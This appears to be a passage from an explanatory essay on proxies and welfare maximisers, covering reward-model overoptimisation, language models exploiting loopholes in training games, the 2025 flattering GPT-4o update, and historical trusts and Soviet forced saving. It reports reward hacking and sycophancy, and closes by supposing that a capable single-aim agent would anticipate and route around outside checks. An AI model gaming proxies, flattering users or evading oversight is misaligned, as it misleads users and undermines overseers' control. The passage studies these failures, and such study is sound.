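Developers often train one model to predict which answers people will prefer, then use its scores to improve another model. Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a fixed "gold" model so that they had a true standard to compare against. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's judgements, selected answers with high proxy scores, and checked how the gold model scored them.

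In one method, a system writes many answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score then roughly follows the formula

R = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the system would normally write, and α and β are numbers that depend on the proxy. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the gold score rises to 2.5 when *d* is 5, falls back to zero when *d* is 10 and then becomes negative, while the proxy score can go on rising. A quantiliser avoids the far end of this curve by limiting how far it moves from normal behaviour. Its designers would need the gold score to make it stop at the peak, and in practice they don't have it.

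The numbers changed smoothly with the size of the proxy model, so Gao and colleagues could predict how high the gold score would get. But the gold score also came from a program, so the curves measure a loss in that program's scores, not in anyone's welfare. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that researchers have since found the same rise and fall in training methods that learn directly from comparisons, without a separate model to score the answers.

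In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, researchers trained language models in four games with hidden loopholes, one of which involved a proxy measure. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. Something similar may have happened outside the laboratory in 2025, when ChatGPT became excessively flattering.

### Whether models have objectives of their own

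A model may also have preferences that nobody wrote into its prompt. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave models choices across many scenarios and checked whether a single consistent set of values could explain the answers. They found that more capable models had more coherent preferences.

If this is right, the arguments about maximisers may apply better to future models than to the small ones that copied their own mistakes. But a model can rank outcomes consistently without trying to bring about the ones it ranks highest. It might always choose curing a disease over finishing a spreadsheet when asked to compare them, and still work on the spreadsheet because someone asked it to. Forcing a model to choose between two options can also produce an answer when it has no real preference, although random answers would not form a consistent ranking.

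The models' behaviour in the investment experiments depended heavily on their instructions. In one test, Menon and colleagues told models to maximise profit and then sent a message asking them to minimise emissions instead. GPT-5.1 kept to the original goal in all its runs, while the Gemini models and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually followed the new request.

Values from training can also compete with a goal in a prompt. Arike and colleagues found that messages drew models away from their goal most effectively when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to show. An email explaining how higher profits would help pension funds worked better than a blunt demand. A maximiser with a fixed objective would have ignored both messages unless they contained new information about how to achieve its goal.

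### Testing total welfare as an objective

None of these experiments gave an agent total welfare as its objective. The objectives were profit, low emissions, the model's own catch of fish or a reward from a simple simulation. In Menon and colleagues' emergency room, the goal conflicted with welfare. Models were told to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, although critical patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step. A model that put the sickest patients first could have saved more lives, but the researchers would have counted this as drift.

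Researchers could test the question more directly by giving a model the doubling fund and telling it that its goal is to maximise total welfare. But a model that saved for 100 periods could still be planning to spend everything in the next, so a longer run would not show that it would save forever.

The researchers could learn more by varying the return on saving. If unspent money lost half its value each period, a maximiser would spend everything at once. A model that kept saving would be following a habit or misunderstanding the task. If the model changed its plan whenever a new growth rate made a different one better, this would be evidence that it was comparing the plans' results. *Instrumental Choices* uses the same method when it compares useful and useless shortcuts.

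A model that passed such a test would still have got its goal from a prompt, and another message might change that goal. To train a model to maximise total welfare by reinforcement learning, researchers would need a program that scored how well people's lives were going. That score would be a proxy for welfare, and training a model hard enough to raise it could eventually lower welfare itself.

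## Observed cases: trusts, planned economies and a chatbot

Experiments with language models last hours or days, but people have put off benefits for much longer outside the laboratory. Some have left money to grow for generations, and the Soviet government made the country invest at the expense of consumption. Companies have trained AI systems on proxies and released them to the public. Nobody in these cases clearly had total welfare as their only goal, so each case tests only part of the worry about maximisers.

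### Benjamin Franklin's two funds

Benjamin Franklin died in 1790 and left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to gather interest for 200 years. *Divvying Up Ben* (DeLeon, 1993) traces the idea to a French mathematician's parody of Franklin, in which a character leaves money to gather interest for 500 years. Franklin thanked the mathematician for the idea.

*Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (1993), a decision of the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts, quotes Franklin's plan for Boston. The city was to lend the money at 5% interest to young married craftsmen who were setting up in business. Franklin expected the fund to hold £131,000 after 100 years. The city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the remaining £31,000 for another century. Franklin expected the fund to hold £4,061,000 at the end of that second century, which the city and the state would share.

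Franklin's arithmetic was correct, since money that earns 5% a year grows about 131-fold in a century. The table shows what happened, with sums from the court, DeLeon and Philanthropy Roundtable's *What “Miracle of Compound Interest”?*. Boston's second starting sum is based on the assumption that the managers kept back the proportion Franklin specified.

| Fund | Start | End | Average growth per year |
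|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, first century | $4,444 | $391,000 | 4.6% |
| Boston, 1893 to 1991 | about $100,000 | $4.65 million | 4.0% |
| Philadelphia, to 1907 | $4,444 | $172,350 | 3.2% |
| Philadelphia, 1907 to 1990 | $39,274 | $2.26 million | 5.0% |

Small differences in growth matter a lot over such periods. At 4% a year, money grows only about 50-fold in a century. *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue* (Yenawine, 1995) puts the two funds' combined value at $6.5 million in 1991, against a forecast of $36 million. Boston's remainder grew about 46-fold in its second century, but American prices rose roughly fifteenfold, so the money could buy only about three times as much.

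The funds also drifted from their purpose. Boston made its last loan to an apprentice in about 1886, partly because there were few apprentices left, and invested most of the money instead. Philadelphia kept lending to individuals, mostly for home mortgages in the last 50 years. It ended with half as much money as Boston, so its managers would look worse if judged by the size of the fund, but Yenawine told DeLeon that Philadelphia had probably done more of what Franklin wanted.

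The waiting continued after the first century was up. Swett's *Guide to the Franklin Fund records* describes a failed lawsuit by Franklin's heirs in 1891, followed by years of argument over who had authority to manage the money. The managers built a technical school, which opened in 1908, 17 years late.

People later tried to end the trust before its second century was over. In 1958 the Massachusetts legislature voted to give the remaining money to the school, which badly needed it. The court refused in 1960, because Franklin had also meant the city and state to receive a gift after 200 years. A 1977 plan to give the money to Boston University also failed. In 1993 the court ruled that the trust had ended on schedule and that the city and state should have the money. Nealon (1993) reported that the school's president had been counting on it and said that the school lived "hand to mouth". According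 to a note later added to a reprint of that report, the legislature then passed a new law giving the school the money.

In Philadelphia, the mayor proposed spending the money on a party with the entertainers Ben Vereen and Aretha Franklin. A judge instead directed most of it towards helping high-school graduates enter trades, crafts and applied sciences.

Franklin's plan resembles the three-period fund more than the endless one. He set a closing date, so he avoided the dilemma that Landesman describes for charities that can always do more by waiting. His money was also meant to help craftsmen while it grew, because it earned interest from loans to them. The sacrifice paid off, but by much less than he had predicted.

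### Peter Thellusson's will

Peter Thellusson, a London merchant banker, made part of his fortune from slavery-related trade and loans to Caribbean slave plantations. When he died in 1797, he left fairly small legacies to his wife and children and put about £600,000 in trust. The trustees were to spend the income on more land until his three sons and the six grandsons already born or conceived had all died. The estate would then go to the eldest male descendant of each son. Nobody alive at Thellusson's death could inherit the trust's assets.

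The Scottish Law Commission reports a forecast from the first lawsuit that the estate would exceed £19 million if the last of the nine lived another 70 years and the money earned 5%. The last of them died in 1856, after 59 years. At 5%, the estate would have grown to about £10.7 million by then, but in 1859 it was worth little more than £500,000, less than Thellusson had put in.

His family had challenged the will within nine months of his death. They lost, but litigation continued for about 60 years and cost around £150,000. The Commission quotes a historian who blamed the shortfall on the family and the lawyers, but that can't be the whole explanation. Even if the estate had paid the entire legal bill on the first day, the bill plus 59 years of lost interest would have come to about £2.7 million, only a quarter of the gap.

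Most of the rest must have come from poor returns. Seymour and Haggerty (2010), in *Slavery Connections of Brodsworth Hall (1600-c.1830)*, report that the trustees had bought 22,500 acres for £734,000 by 1834, often at higher than average prices. Up to 1819, the English estates brought in £37,275, of which £23,747 went on taxes, repairs and other costs. A fund that earns 3% a year and loses two thirds of that to costs does not double in 59 years.

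Thellusson wanted a great landed estate for his family, not the highest total welfare. The plan failed by his own standard, because his children went without the money and their descendants received no more than he could have given his children directly. He was wrong about the returns, and the size of the promised fortune gave his relatives a reason to fight for it.

### Laws against waiting

Parliament did not know that the estate would fail to grow. Its members feared that such fortunes would put too much property in the hands of one person, and in 1800 they passed the Accumulations Act by 50 votes to 3. The Act did not apply to Thellusson's own will. From then on, someone who made a trust could have its income saved up for only one of four periods:

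- their own lifetime
- 21 years after their death
- the childhood of anyone alive or conceived when they died
- the childhood of anyone who would have been entitled to the income as an adult

At 5% a year, money grows less than threefold in 21 years, so the Act removed most of the reward for waiting. The explanatory notes to the *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* describe the old rule as a direct response to the Thellusson case. The 2009 Act removed the limit for new private trusts in England and Wales but kept one for charities, which can usually accumulate income for no more than 21 years. Landesman's founders would therefore face a stricter limit there than a banker setting up a private trust for his descendants.

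In *The Rise of the Perpetual Trust*, Dukeminier and Krier report that at least 17 US jurisdictions had also dropped an old rule against tying up property indefinitely in private trusts, mainly because a federal tax made very long trusts attractive.

Private charitable foundations in the United States, which usually get their money from one person, family or company, face a different kind of rule. Since 1969, federal law has required them to pay out a minimum amount each year. The minimum is now about 5% of the value of their investments, and a foundation that pays less owes a penalty tax. Suppose a foundation has $100 million and earns 5% a year after inflation. If it pays out 5% a year, it still has $100 million a century later. If it paid out nothing, it would have about $13 billion.

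The rule forces foundations to spend something, but they can still last forever, and most donors set no closing date. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Going for Broke* cites Julius Rosenwald, the president of the retailer Sears, Roebuck, who warned in 1929 that trustees who grow old in their posts tend to care more about conserving funds than about getting the most use from them. If he was right, such trustees come to want the means for its own sake, but he offered this as an opinion and gave no measurements. He required his own fund to close 25 years after his death.

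### The case for investing now and giving later

The economist Philip Trammell has defended waiting to give. In *Dynamic Public Good Provision under Time Preference Heterogeneity* (2021), he models donors who discount the future at different rates. Most people would rather have benefits soon, and interest rates partly reflect this impatience. A donor who cares equally about people at all dates can take advantage of this by investing while less patient donors pay for today's needs, then giving later from a larger fund.

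Trammell's patient donor is closer to a maximiser of total welfare than Franklin or Thellusson was. In the simple saving model with a σ of 1, this donor should spend a share of the fund each year equal to the discount rate. If the only reason to discount is a 0.1% yearly risk of losing everything, that comes to $100,000 a year from a fund of $100 million. American law would require a foundation of that size to spend about $5 million a year.

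How much the donor should spend each year depends heavily on the risk that lawsuits, theft, new laws or trustees with other aims will divert the money. If the yearly chance of this is 2%, the donor should spend $2 million a year. The survival of Franklin's funds for two centuries is only weak evidence that the risk is low, because they are famous partly because they survived, and we can infer little from two survivors about how many similar funds disappeared.

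Patient donors also have to assume that good uses for the money will remain. Franklin could not have known that apprentices would become scarce. A fund with a broader purpose could adapt, but its trustees would have more freedom to spend the money on something its founder would have disliked.

### Forced saving in the Soviet Union

Franklin and Thellusson gave up their own money, whereas from 1928 Joseph Stalin's government imposed sacrifices on millions of other people. It forced peasants onto collective farms, took their grain at low prices, and used the grain to feed industrial workers and pay for foreign machinery. A famine in 1932 and 1933 killed millions.

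Soviet economists had a theory that justified delaying consumption. In 1928 Grigory Feldman, of the state planning agency, modelled an economy that could use its machinery to make either consumer goods or more machinery. The more it devoted to making machinery, the less people could consume at first and the faster their consumption could grow later. As in the models of endless saving, an economy that made only machinery would never produce any consumer goods.

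*Was Stalin Necessary for Russia's Economic Development?* (Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues, 2013) compares Stalin's economy with one in which the Tsarist trends had continued. It uses a growth model with two sectors, agriculture and the rest of the economy, fitted to data from Tsarist Russia between 1885 and 1913 and from the Soviet Union between 1928 and 1940. The model measures how productive each sector was and how far barriers and policies kept workers, capital and goods from their best uses.

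Between 1928 and 1940, people lost welfare equivalent to a 24% cut in their consumption. After 1941, they gained welfare equivalent to a 16% increase. For someone born in 1928, the net loss was 1%. These figures exclude the harm done by political repression.

How good the policy looks depends on the discount rate. At 4% a year, the 13 years from 1928 to 1940 get about 41% of the weight of the whole future, so a 24% loss in those years roughly balances a 16% gain in all later ones. A planner who counted every year equally would give those 13 years far less weight and would approve of the policy if the gain lasted.

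The later gain doesn't show that Stalin's plan was the best one available. That gain is a projection from trends in the late 1930s, and productivity generally stayed below its earlier trend, so people got less for their sacrifice than they might have. Cheremukhin and colleagues also compared the Soviet Union with Japan, which industrialised without Stalin's methods, and concluded that his policies had not been necessary. If they are right, a planner who wanted the highest total welfare would have undermined that aim by choosing those policies, even though later generations gained.

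Historians disagree about whether Soviet planners meant to sacrifice consumption in order to raise it later. In *Farm to Factory* (2003), Robert Allen argued that investment in heavy industry raised living standards by the late 1930s, which fits that aim. Paul Gregory, who used Soviet archives for *The Political Economy of Stalinism* (2004), described leaders who mainly wanted investment and gave workers enough to keep them working. Stalin also had military reasons. In 1931 he said that the Soviet Union was 50 to 100 years behind the advanced countries and had to catch up in ten years or be crushed.

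The Soviet government went on exporting grain while peasants starved, which is hard to reconcile with a concern for total welfare. If Stalin mainly wanted military strength and control, he pursued his own goals at the expense of the people he ruled. In that case, the example shows that forced saving can harm people, but not that an agent maximising welfare would choose it.

### An update that flattered users

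The trusts and the Soviet government put off benefits for too long or at too high a cost. OpenAI made nearly the opposite mistake in April 2025, when it gave too much weight to what users liked in the moment. It released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version tried to please users by flattering them, confirming their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions.

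OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals that score qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An invented example shows how a change in weight can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. The honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6 if approval makes up 20% of the total score, but the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8 if approval makes up 40%.

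OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. Its release process had no test for flattery, and its other tests looked good. A small number of users tried the model and seemed to like it, but this trial relied partly on the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded, so it was a poor way to find out whether approval had become misleading. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

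OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had noticed a problem, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback and says the company will give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That is probably a better proxy, but people can also be satisfied for a long time with advice that harms them.

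This account comes from the company responsible, which called it an early assessment. The company published no experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, and no measure of the harm to users. The episode is still good evidence that a proxy can mislead experienced developers in a product that hundreds of millions of people use.

The chatbot case is much weaker evidence about maximisers. OpenAI combined user approval with other signals, and nothing in its account suggests that the model planned to win approval or tried to keep its new behaviour. The company could restore the old version without resistance from the model.

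### Outside checks

In every case, something outside the original plan helped limit the damage or end the wait. Franklin's closing date held because courts enforced it. Costs kept Thellusson's estate small, and Parliament stopped others from copying him. After Stalin died in 1953, his successors put more resources into housing and consumer goods. OpenAI withdrew its update within days because it still controlled the model and users' reactions had exposed the problem.

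These checks worked on people with mixed motives and limited foresight. A capable agent with a single aim would try to predict them. Thellusson did this to a small extent. His will asked Parliament to leave his arrangements alone, and if his sons' male lines died out, the money would go towards paying off the national debt. The Scottish Law Commission suggests that he may have included the debt provision to win the authorities' favour.

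An agent with better foresight might have settled with the family, or moved the money to a country with more favourable laws. It might also have seen that land would earn too little after costs, and so given Thellusson's children the money at once.
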